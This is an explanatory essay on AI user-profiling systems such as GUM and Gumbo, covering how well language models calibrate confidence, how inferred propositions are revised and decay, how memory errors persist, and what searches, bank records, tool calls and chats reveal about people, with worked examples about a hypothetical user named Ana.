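Larger models can update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and still give unstable answers. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, that one is a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them has recently performed surgery. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, before and after hearing about the surgery. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses of each sex operate. Their final probabilities came close to what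 Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, but depended heavily on the order of the questions. When Claude first had to say how often doctors and nurses operate, its final probability that the person who had operated was the doctor was exactly 100% in all 210 sessions. When that question came last, its median answer was 95%. A probability of exactly 100% is a problem for a profile that is supposed to change, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can move it.

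The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares prompts that ask for the same confidence in different ways, such as on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, and finds that stated confidence is not very robust to these changes, although it is more stable in larger models.

Life expectancy is one of the easiest tests of claims about people, because public tables hold the answers. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models a person's sex and an age they had already reached, then asked for an estimate of their age at death and the probability that it was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the probability from life tables was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the averages were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose as the range widened, but far too little, so the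 models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the GUM's model, did badly on this test. Its average confidence was 72.0%, but its guesses had a 53.5% chance of being right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. This is a decent reason to expect better confidence scores from a GUM built on a newer model. Shaikh and colleagues also tell their model to be conservative, and the people who checked their GUM's propositions found its scores, if anything, too low.

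Even strong models can go badly wrong when the answer can't be looked up in a table. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 67%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong.

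Lee then took away the three options and asked for an age. Even Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager correctly only 26% of the time, though Lee accepted any answer within three years of 17 and any range that included it. This open-ended question is closer to a GUM's job, since a GUM isn't given a short list of possible answers. Lee picked the answers because they run against stereotype, and three texts can't show how often this kind of error happens. But a profile is most likely to mislead about people who don't fit the usual pattern.

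Some evidence suggests that models have better information about their own accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside several models that tracked fairly well whether an answer was right but was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal made it more accurate. A GUM's designers could try this because they run open models whose internals they can read, but a company that builds on another firm's closed model could not.

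Shaikh and colleagues also hope that people will eventually run GUMs on their own devices, which would keep the traces private. That generally means using smaller models, which are poor at judging their own confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. GUMs that run on people's own devices may therefore have the least useful scores, at least until small models improve.

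Larger models don't necessarily give reliable confidence scores either. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a program that guesses at random and reports its actual odds of being right.

Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful for ranking. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tests GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 31 prediction datasets, where their probabilities were often consistently too high or consistently too low. Predictions near 0 or 1 still tended to be more accurate, so a system could use the scores to decide when to withhold a claim. A consistent error is also fairly easy to correct if someone checks enough claims to measure it.

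Confidence scores for user profiles are difficult to check. *Conf-Profile* (2025) presents a method for inferring people's age, occupation, education and life stage, among other things. Its raw scores were so unevenly spread that the researchers sorted them into five groups of about equal size before applying any cut-off. This makes a cut-off easier to choose, but it can't show that 80% of the claims in the "80%" group are true. Only the people profiled could confirm that, and they would have to review many claims about themselves.

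Confidence scores would need to be rechecked over time, because a claim like "Ana is employed" can be true in February and false in April. The tests in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) leave out claims whose truth changes over time, which make up a large share of a profile. The paper also warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average.

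### When Gumbo interrupts

Gumbo, the assistant that runs on a GUM, uses a probability, P, to decide whether a suggestion is worth showing. P is the model's separate estimate of how likely the user is to find some value in the suggestion. The propositions and their scores affect P only by being in the model's prompt.

Shaikh and colleagues compare the expected utility (the probability-weighted average payoff) of interrupting with that of staying silent. B is the benefit of a useful suggestion, C_FP is the cost of a false positive (an unwanted interruption), and C_FN is the cost of a false negative (failing to offer needed help).

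Interrupting: P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP

Staying silent: −P × C_FN

Gumbo interrupts if the first line is larger than the second. Moving every term that contains P to the left gives

P × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP

and therefore

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

With B = 5, C_FP = 4 and C_FN = 2, the threshold is 4/11, or about 0.36.

Suppose Gumbo has drafted a claim for unemployment benefit, which is useful to Ana only if she has lost her job. If its confidence that she has lost her job is 24%, it stays silent. It interrupts her at 72%, and also at 43%, the figure that allows for voluntary job changes. If she is sharing her screen in a meeting and the penalty for a false alarm is 8 instead of 4, the threshold for interrupting rises to 8/15, or 0.53. Gumbo would then interrupt at 72% but not at 43%, so treating the two signs as independent would put the draft on her screen by mistake.

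The same language model produces the propositions, their scores and P, and also rates B, C_FP and C_FN from 1 to 10. If it has misread Ana's situation, it will probably overrate both the benefit of the suggestion and its probability, and both errors make the suggestion more likely to pass. The rating scale also limits how high the threshold can be. Even with C_FP at 10 and the other two at 1, the threshold is only 10/12, so any suggestion with P above 0.83 passes. The published prompt tells the model to consider how disruptive unsolicited help would be to the user's workflow and focus, but does not mention embarrassment or who else might see the help.

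B and C_FN also overlap. The model rates how helpful the suggestion would be (B) and how critical help is if the user really needs it (C_FN), and a designer might reasonably think these are nearly the same question. Without C_FN, the threshold in the example would be 4/9, or 0.44, so counting the stakes twice makes Gumbo more likely to interrupt. Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions got through because the rule evaluates each one without considering how many others the user has just seen. They added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

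The rule itself is much older. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and decided whether to open the user's calendar. Its probability came from a classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The classifier kept learning from what the user did next, so LookOut could check its guesses against behaviour, at least on the narrow question of whether someone wanted their calendar. Gumbo turns a thumbs up or down into a new observation for the GUM, but the model still has to infer how that feedback should change its scores.

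Horvitz also gave the program a third choice, asking the user. Asking does less harm than a wrong action and less good than a right one, so it is best at intermediate probabilities. LookOut therefore had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. Users could set the thresholds themselves, or enter their own values for the outcomes and let the program calculate them. Gumbo's published rule has one threshold, and the model sets it. One of the five people who tried Gumbo suggested that it ask about its low-confidence guesses, and said they would have been happier with a suggestion if it had checked first.

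## How are propositions revised when new evidence arrives?

The confidence score that a GUM first gives a proposition may change later. When an observation leads to a new proposition, the system looks for older propositions on the same subject, and a language model decides whether to rewrite them. Shaikh and colleagues run this cycle for every observation, so a profile built up over months depends heavily on how well the revision process works.

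### Finding the older propositions

One observation can produce several propositions and trigger hundreds of searches, so the search has to be fast. Shaikh and colleagues start with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keyword. An old proposition scores higher the more often it contains the new one's words. The formula corrects for length and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A match on "salary" therefore raises the score a lot, but a match on "Ana" adds almost nothing because her name appears in nearly every proposition about her.

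The system multiplies this score by a weight for age and then applies a diversity rule, maximum marginal relevance. It picks propositions one at a time, each time choosing the candidate with the highest value of half its age-adjusted score minus half its similarity to the closest proposition already picked. This keeps near-duplicates from filling the results, which is useful for an assistant that needs a varied picture of the user. It is less useful for revision, where the system should find near-duplicates and merge them.

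A language model then compares the new proposition with each one the search found and labels the pair identical, similar or unrelated. If the new proposition is that the user is periodically distracted by ice cream recipes, "User appears distracted by ice cream recipes" would be identical, "User might have a sweet tooth" similar and "User is a CS Ph.D. student" unrelated. The system skips the new proposition if the two are identical, revises the old one if they are similar and adds the new one to the profile if they are unrelated.

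The published prompt has the model judge how similar two propositions are and doesn't mention contradiction. Two propositions that contradict each other are usually on the same topic, so the model would probably label them similar and send them to the revision step along with pairs that agree.

### What age does to a proposition

The language model also gives each proposition a decay score, which ends up between 0 and 1 like the confidence score. The weight for age is

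weight = exp(−α × 2 × days)

where α is the decay score and days is the proposition's age. At α = 1.0, a proposition keeps 14% of its weight after one day, and at 0.6 it keeps 30%. At 0.1, it keeps 82% after a day, 25% after a week and 0.2% after a month. A higher score therefore means faster fading.

Shaikh and colleagues' description of the decay score contradicts the formula. They give 1.0 to "Author is a Ph.D. student", which they say decays slowly, and 0.6 to the passing fact that the author is debugging a memory leak. With these values, the formula would make the author's student status fade faster than the debugging session. Gumbo's prompt for rating suggestions matches the description, with 10 meaning useful in the long term. But the paper's main example of revision fits the formula better, because its final proposition describes a lasting habit and has a decay score of 1 out of 10.

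This may be only an error in the write-up. If the software does combine the formula with the scale in the description, it ranks lasting facts lower and favours fleeting ones. GUM's official *Core API Reference* doesn't settle the matter. It shows that a query runs a BM25 search but does not give the formula that adjusts for age.

Even if the scores run in the right direction, the formula reduces weight quickly. At 0.1, the weight halves every three and a half days, so a food allergy that came up once in January would count for almost nothing by March. When all the matches are old, their scores shrink towards zero but the similarity penalty does not, so the results after the first pick would depend mostly on how much the candidates differ from one another rather than on their relevance.

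A proposition ranks lower in search results as it ages, but it stays in the profile with the same confidence score unless a revision changes it. If "Ana is looking for a job" had a confidence of 0.8 in March and hasn't been revised, it still has 0.8 in October. A query returns three propositions by default, so an old one often won't appear. It can still appear, with its original score, when nothing newer matches the query.

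Mem0, which supplies memory software for AI applications, uses a gentler form of decay. Its changelog describes an optional setting that multiplies a memory's search score by between 0.3 and 1.5 and never removes a candidate. The setting also boosts recently used memories, so a false memory could keep its rank because searches keep finding it, even if no new evidence supports it.

### From two sixes to a ten

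In the revision step, the language model receives the old and new propositions with their observations, explanations and scores. It writes a new proposition, a new explanation and new scores, and can revise several propositions at once. The published method has no formula for combining the old confidence with the new one.

In Shaikh and colleagues' example, the old proposition, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, is that the user viewed ice cream recipes while writing. The new one, also a 6, is that the user messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10.

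Bayes' rule supports a much smaller increase. Suppose the claim starts at 50%, and either sign alone would raise it to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the signs are independent, together they raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. It would take 12 such signs to reach 99%, and no number of them would reach 100%.

The revised claim is also stronger than the old one. Someone who is regularly distracted by recipes must look at them periodically, so on the same evidence the revised claim can't be more probable than the old one.

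The score of 10 seems too high, because Shaikh and colleagues' instructions reserve scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence, and "regularly" is a generalisation from two incidents. In its favour, the score measures support, the GUM's scores tend to be too low, and the first author admits that ice cream recipes are their favourite distraction from writing. Shaikh and colleagues also found that calibration got much worse when they removed retrieval, so the revision cycle seems to help overall.

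Revision can also lower a score, especially when propositions conflict. If a score falls to zero, the system keeps the proposition so users can see what it previously inferred, but hides it from queries by default. If the revision step's search also skips hidden propositions, later evidence can't restore one, and the system would have to write it again.

GUM's database gives each proposition a version number and a label that groups its revisions, so earlier wordings can be kept. A version of GUM's *Core API Reference* for what appears to be a modified build includes the code that handles updates. That code turns similar propositions into new versions, and it links the new observation to every candidate proposition before the model has classified them. If those candidates include older propositions from the search, one that the model then labels as different could stay linked to an unrelated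 observation, and a user who followed the link would find evidence that doesn't support the proposition.

*Reglos* (2026) presents a personal memory system that never rewrites a stored fact. When a user changes their mind, the system marks the old fact as no longer valid and keeps it as history. A separate nightly process rewrites the user's profile from the facts that are still current, so a bad summary can't change the stored facts. Revision is easier for Reglos than for a GUM because Reglos works from what users say, and people often announce a change of mind, while bank and browser data rarely contain such an announcement.

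### Ana in April

On 28 April, Ana receives a payment of about her old salary from a company that has never paid her before. The system adds the proposition "Ana has started a job with a new employer" with a confidence of 0.8. Suppose her profile still holds four propositions from March.

| Proposition from March | What the April payment implies | Keyword shared with the new proposition |
|---|---|---|
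| Ana's employer did not pay her in March | Still true of March | "employer" |
| Ana has lost her job | Wrong about the present, uncertain about March | "job" |
| Ana is looking for a job | Probably over | "job" |
| Ana is short of money | Unclear without her balance | None |

The first proposition can stay because it includes a date. If the system had written "Ana's employer has not paid her this month", that would have become misleading on 1 April. The GUM's database records when the system created and last updated a proposition, but it has no field for the period in which the claim holds, so the wording has to include that period.

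"Ana has lost her job" could mean that she is out of work now or that her employer dismissed her in March. The payment nearly rules out the first. We can estimate the probability of the second from the 175 people in the earlier calculation who had a missing salary and visited job sites. Of these, 76 had lost their job, 79 were changing jobs voluntarily and about 20 had another explanation, such as a late payroll. If, by the end of April, new employers have paid 30% of those who lost their job, 80% of those who changed voluntarily and none of the others, the people paid include 23 who lost their job and 63 who chose to leave. The probability that Ana lost hers therefore falls from 43% to 27%.

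A good revision would say that Ana changed employers in the spring and leave the reason open. It would also be less intrusive than one that records a dismissal, which she might not want anyone to know about. A language model that merges propositions into one fluent sentence could easily write that Ana found a new job after losing her old one, which fits every trace but has about a one in four chance of being true.

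"Ana is short of money" would probably stay unchanged. It shares no keyword with the new proposition, so BM25 wouldn't find it. Shaikh and colleagues note that a search based on neural embeddings, which compare meanings, could replace BM25, and this might connect a salary with money. The GUM also links propositions only to the observations that support them, not to each other, so dropping the guess about Ana's job would not affect the claim about her finances, even if that claim depended entirely on the guess.

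Whether the system should drop the claim depends on its basis. If the system inferred it only from the supposed job loss, the claim has lost most of its support. If the system also saw a low balance, the balance is independent evidence for it. Ana has lived on February's salary for two months, so even with a new job she may be shorter of money in late April than she was in March. The system should reopen the claim and check the balance.

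*STALE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, tests for such problems. It uses the term implicit conflict for an observation that invalidates an older memory without directly negating it. For example, someone who said they live in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The benchmark also covers cascading invalidation, in which one change undermines other memories.

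Updating the profile may not change the assistant's answers. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) examines assistants that have stored a user's new situation but still give answers based on the old one. It proposes checking each draft answer before sending it. A model lists the premises the draft depends on and marks each as valid, stale or unknown. A draft depends on a premise if changing the premise would change the substance of the answer, even if the answer doesn't mention it. For example, if ChatGPT advised Ana to move somewhere cheaper, the advice could depend on her having no income without mentioning her job.

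*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which an assistant recognises the newer memory but gives an answer that looks mostly right and still reflects an outdated profile. It recommends labelling old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or historical, because favouring recent memories does not solve the problem on its own. "Ana is looking for a job" would be labelled historical in April, but an assistant could still use it to explain her March browsing.

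### How errors build up

Treating related signs as independent inflated the estimate of Ana's job loss, and the error grows as traces accumulate. Ten screenshots from one evening, each worth 60% alone, would take a claim to 98% if treated as independent. The GUM has some protection because it can skip a new proposition that is identical to an old one, but a paraphrase that the model labels as similar still goes to revision. The model then receives the underlying observations and could detect that they all come from the same evening, but no rule makes it discount them.

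Passive observation also makes it easy to mistake an event for a habit. Two ice cream incidents leave observations that mention ice cream, while a week of uninterrupted writing leaves many more that don't, so a keyword search for ice cream won't find the evidence against "regularly". In the email evaluation, some GUMs gave too much weight to one part of a participant's life, such as a hobby or a recent purchase.

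In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study about memory in AI companions, participants objected to broad labels drawn from a few disclosures. One complained that the companion still labelled them as very guarded even when they spoke openly. These accounts come from a few users, but they show how a label can persist after a user's behaviour contradicts it.

The same participants described circumstances that had ended but stayed in the AI's memory. One person's companion still treated their cold as current weeks later. Another participant wanted their companion to forget a temporary mood, or remember it for a week at most. In a third person's role-play, about two years had passed in the story and the character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student.

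A system that only observes people is likely to have more trouble detecting when a circumstance has ended than a companion that people talk to. Someone with a cold may search for symptoms and order medicine, then stop when they recover. The GUM's age weight would lower the proposition about the cold in search results within days or weeks, but its confidence score would stay the same.

A profile can also reflect the effects of the system's own suggestions. When a user gives a suggestion a thumbs down, the GUM receives the sentence "User disliked the following suggestion", followed by the suggestion, so the cause is recorded. Other effects are not labeled this way. One participant had long put off listening to a podcast that their advisor had recommended. After Gumbo brought it up, they listened to it and worked on the subject for hours. The screen observer would have recorded those hours as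 strong interest, without recording that Gumbo had prompted it.

If Gumbo suggested a page about unemployment benefit to Ana in March, she might open it out of curiosity. People with and without jobs might be about equally likely to click on such a suggestion, so the visit would be almost worthless as evidence that she had lost her job. A system that ignored the effect of its own suggestion would count the visit as another sign of job loss, much as the human experts in the Lumière study misread users' reactions to their advice.

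*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines this loop in agents that store records of their own work and reuse them as examples. A wrong record can lead an agent to a wrong result, which the agent then stores as a new record. In the paper's experiments, AgentDriver, an agent for driving tasks, immediately fell behind a version whose records the researchers had corrected. When they added noise to the agent's starting memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even when the memory stayed fixed.

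*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates a stored error's effect on what an agent does next from its effect on the new general lessons the agent writes from that behaviour. According to the paper, errors do not inevitably grow in this way. Both papers study agents learning to do tasks, so they are indirect evidence about user profiles, but a GUM has the same kind of loop whenever a suggestion changes what the user does.

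Planted errors can last a long time in an assistant's memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports tests on an assistant that remembers text and images, using 20 scenes and one model. Distorting a stored record raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. The increase in wrong answers was 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but 10 points when other records or saved images did. This is a good reason to keep the original observations, as the GUM does.

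Research on memory errors tends to focus on lost information. *MemTrace* (2026) sorts a memory system's failures into five types: failing to capture a fact, damaging it in an update, deleting it, failing to retrieve it, and answering wrongly despite having the right evidence. None of these covers adding a false claim that no source contained, such as money trouble that Ana doesn't have, so a system could avoid all five and still hold a profile full of bad guesses.

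Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tested how an error spreads through a conversation. They built 144 dialogues and replaced one assistant reply in each with either a correct version or one containing a single false claim. They then passed the false claim on through the assistant's memory, the user's next question, both or neither. Its influence generally faded over later turns, but lasted longer when the claim entered through memory. Even after the error had disappeared from ordinary replies, it could remain in memory or make the model lean towards the wrong answer.

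Xiao and colleagues found that repairing the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly assumes that Ana lost her job, and she stops mentioning it. That is closest to repairing the questions, so most of the problem would remain if the guess is already in memory. The researchers used two small models with 7 billion parameters each and planted the errors themselves, so their results concern how long errors last, not how often an assistant makes them.

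## Which personal circumstances can be inferred, and from which traces?

A system's ability to infer someone's health, money, work or relationships depends on the traces it collects. In the most detailed recent test on purchases, a language model detected pregnancy fairly well but could not detect job loss at all. Researchers have used other measures for searches, tool calls, chats and public posts. Some count how often a guess about a person is right, and others count how many anonymous records can be matched to a name, so the percentages below can't be ranked against each other.

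### Browsing and searches

A browser history shows which pages were open and when. A search log also records the words a person typed, which often state a worry directly, such as "how to answer a debt collector". People also look up symptoms for their parents and legal questions for their friends, so neither record shows whose worry it is.

In 2006 AOL released a large set of search logs without users' names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) used them to test whether an AI agent could identify the searchers. The researchers took long histories that contained clues to a location, removed those in which people had searched for their own name or pasted in a CV, and chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini drew up a rough profile from each history and searched the web for someone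 who fitted it. In 10 of the 40 cases, it named a specific person whom the researchers could match to the searches through public records.

In one case, an agent started from repeated searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and venues tied to a particular lifestyle. Each clue fitted many people, but only one person in public records fitted them all. Linking a search history to a name also links that person to any searches in it about illness, lawsuits or money trouble.

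The 10 cases out of 40 don't show how many people could be identified from their searches, because Ko and colleagues picked histories rich in clues. A system on someone's own computer doesn't need to identify the user. The useful part for that system is the rough profile of job, location and interests, but the researchers did not score how accurate those profiles were.

### Bank and card records

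Some payees on a bank record, such as a maternity clinic or a wedding venue, are almost enough to identify a circumstance. An online shop's records are more specific because they include the product.

Researchers predicted personal traits from spending before language models could read bank statements. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) combined two million spending records with personality questionnaires from 2,193 users of a British money management app. They trained a model on most of these people and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.15 for five broad personality traits and reached 0.33 for materialism. Squaring these correlations shows that spending accounted for about 2% of the variation in the broad traits and 11% in materialism. In *Inferring psychological traits from spending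 categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues later studied 1,306 bank customers and also used patterns in their spending over time.

In *Leveraging fine-grained transaction data for customer life event predictions*, De Caigny, Coussement and de Bock (2020) used about 60 million debit transactions from 132,000 customers of a European financial company to predict who would move home, have a child, start a relationship or end one. Their model treated customers who paid the same payees as similar, and it predicted all four events significantly better than random guessing. That is a low bar, but it was an early sign that a list of payees carries information about events such as a breakup.

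The best evidence on health comes from a British bank. In the UK, a person can give someone power of attorney to manage their money in case they lose the mental capacity to do it. When the appointed person registers with the bank, the bank asks whether the customer has lost that capacity. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,742 customers who had lost it with 50,226 similar customers, using records from the ten years before registration.

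Over the last five of those years, the share who paid for hotels was 9.6 percentage points lower in the first group, and the share who bought clothes was 9.1 points lower. The share who paid for gas and electricity was 5.1 points higher. Some differences, such as more spending on charity and insurance, appeared about ten years before registration. Financial errors such as lost cards and forgotten PINs appeared about two years before it.

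These are differences between large groups, and Trendl and colleagues did not try to predict which individuals would decline. Many healthy people in their seventies also stop booking hotels. The largest gap they highlight, 29.8 points, was in payments of attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need help with personal care, so these payments almost directly reveal the circumstance. The researchers could not track cash spending, and some comparison customers may have had unreported decline.

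Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026), in *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, gave a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, the Amazon purchases of about 5,000 Americans who had also answered a survey about their lives. The model estimated the probability of ten circumstances for each person. The researchers measured its success by AUC, which for pregnancy is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen person who reported a pregnancy than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

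| Circumstance reported in the survey | People who reported it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 145 | 0.82 |
| New child | 159 | 0.79 |
| Wheelchair use | 98 | 0.72 |
| Diabetes | 613 | 0.60 |
| Marijuana use | 1,190 | 0.60 |
| Moving home | 1,085 | 0.54 |
| Alcohol use | 2,351 | 0.53 |
| Cigarette use | 901 | 0.52 |
| Job loss | 594 | 0.50 |
| Divorce | 63 | 0.49 |

The model did best on circumstances that require particular products. Expectant parents buy things that few other people buy, while losing a job doesn't call for any special product. Pregnancy is uncommon, so even an AUC of 0.82 can produce many false alarms. The result for divorce is very uncertain because only 63 people reported one. The model's age estimates from the same purchases were off by about eight years on average.

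The result for job loss doesn't apply to bank accounts. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system uses only item names and ignores dates, so it could not detect a sudden drop in spending, and an Amazon history doesn't show salary payments. Ana's bank record would be much stronger evidence of job loss than her shopping history.

A language model may still be the wrong tool for finding a missing payment. *Financial Transaction Retrieval and Contextual Evidence for Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning* (Sakhno, Tomilov et al., 2026) reports that general-purpose language models struggle with tables of events spread over time. The system it describes first summarises the transactions and applies fixed rules to find patterns. Without any labelled examples, it raised the score for predicting which customers would leave from 0.19 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule that checks for a salary at the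 end of each month would probably find Ana's missing payment more reliably than a model reading her whole statement.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues have also deployed their method at a major Japanese bank, where it profiles tens of millions of customers for marketing. Running a language model on each customer would cost too much, so the system prompts it to describe what a payment to or from a given payee usually means. About 50,000 combinations of payee and direction account for roughly 95% of the transaction log, though the system skips payees it can't match to a single business. Customers who share a combination get the same descriptions, each scored by the model's estimate of how many of them it fits. The method resembles Rich's stereotypes from the 1970s, with payees as the triggers.

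One payee was a company that offers housekeeping, babysitting and elderly care. For people who paid it, the top description was a busy parent in a two-income household (0.45), followed by someone easing the burden of caring for an elderly relative (0.25). For people it paid, the top description was an employee (0.50). So by the model's estimate, more than half of the paying customers are not busy parents. Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that the scores are calibrated, and they measured accuracy only on the Amazon data because the bank's records are confidential.

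Purchases often mislead because people buy things for others. The model sometimes allowed for this, as when it inferred from a baby registry purchase that a friend or relative had had a child (0.95). But it inferred from a personal development workbook that the buyer had recently started "a mental health or therapy journey" (0.45), though the book could have been a gift. It likewise inferred from a memoir, which could also have been a gift, that the buyer was undergoing "a significant personal identity reevaluation" (0.55).

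### Tool calls

An AI assistant that books a trip or compares prices sends requests to outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting assistants to tools. Each tool call leaves a record of the service used, what the assistant asked for and the result. Beyond these explicit details, a series of map requests could suggest where someone lives, whether they have trouble walking and, from the times and destinations, what religion they practise.

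*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a language model could infer personal attributes from an assistant's tool calls, without access to the conversation. Real records of this kind are private, so the study used 1,000 synthetic people whose characteristics matched population statistics. For every person, a simulated user gave an assistant four tasks, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The assistant used real tools and made 67,950 calls in total. Another model then guessed 17 attributes of each person, such as citizenship and religion.

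| What the guessing model received | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes to guess | 17.97% |
| Names of tools and order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus the details of each request | 27.71% |
| Everything from one task | 26.25% |
| Everything from all four tasks | 32.77% |

Given everything from one task, the model was right about eight percentage points more often than when it guessed without that information. Three other models performed similarly, scoring between 25% and 28%, so the choice of a weak model doesn't explain the modest result. Tool names alone didn't help. Most of the information was in the requests, which contain places, budgets and search terms.

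The models almost never recovered specific identifiers. For each person in each of the four tasks, they guessed a name, a phone number, an email address and a government identifier. Only 35 of these 16,000 guesses were right, 34 of them names and one a phone number. The models did far better on religion (50.03%) and citizenship (57.73%), although they could have made some of those correct guesses without any calls.

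Duan and colleagues made the model guess every attribute, which a real system doesn't have to do. In another test, the model could first choose the attributes that the calls seemed to support. It chose 17% of all attributes and was right on 46% of those. A profile built this way would be shorter and more accurate, but more than half of its claims would still be wrong.

Search results are one source of confusion. A request for flights contains the user's destination, while the results may list dozens of hotels and airlines that the user never picks. This may be why adding the results to the requests lowered the score slightly, from 27.71% to 26.25%. The figures could also be too high or too low because the users are simulated, and may behave more predictably than real people or leave fewer clues.

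### Chats

People tell chatbots many things outright, so an assistant needs less inference to learn about an illness or a job search from a chat than from a bank statement. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT kept from such conversations. The study recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories across 65 of them, in the older format of separate notes.

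The researchers found explicit user requests to save only 84 of these memories, or 4%. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". The examples they list are English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed half, ChatGPT would have saved more than nine in ten memories without being asked.

About 28% of the memories held personal data as European law defines it, such as a name or details of someone's economic or social identity. Special-category data, which covers especially sensitive facts such as health and religion, appeared in 7%. Health information was the most common type, found in the memories of 35% of participants. One memory recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user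 asks.

These shares are rough because a language model, GPT-4o, did the labelling. To check the personal-data labels, two researchers labelled 100 memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time. For comparison, a labeller that never found any personal data would be correct about 72% of the time if 28% of memories really contained some. The 7% figure is especially uncertain, since a few wrong labels in a hundred would change it a lot.

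Dash and colleagues also found psychological content in 52% of memories. Agreement between the model and the human labellers was much higher here, at 93%. The category is broad and includes goals and preferences as well as emotions and beliefs. About three-quarters of the psychological memories recorded a desire, and only 14% an emotion. "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" is more typical than a note about loneliness, though the data contained both.

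Most of the memories stayed close to what people had typed. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's earlier messages and memories and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not read. This test checks memories against the user's words, so a memory would pass even if the user had been joking or writing on behalf of a friend.

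The mistakes tend to come from treating a request as a trait of the user. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is likely, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else's party. Another asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The same error could turn a question about a friend's debts into a note about the user's own. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites such questions to make them less personal before the user sends them.

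Chats also contain enough detail to identify some people. Ko and colleagues masked names and other direct identifiers in 30 ChatGPT conversations with private content, then gave the conversations to an agent with web access. It correctly named one person from clues about their workplace, research topic, location and publications. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a large group. In a separate test on redacted interviews with scientists, the agent identified six people, mostly by matching descriptions of their methods to published papers. Ko and colleagues think chats are riskier than search logs in one respect, because an assistant asks follow-up questions. A search for "knee pain" reveals little, but someone chatting about it may mention when and where they got hurt, and during which sport.

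### Public posts

Strangers can read a person's public posts without access to that person's devices or accounts. A post contains what its writer chose to publish, and sometimes a time and place. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with only a person's name and main affiliation. It searches the web, reads the most promising pages, adds or corrects facts and uses what it has found to write new searches.

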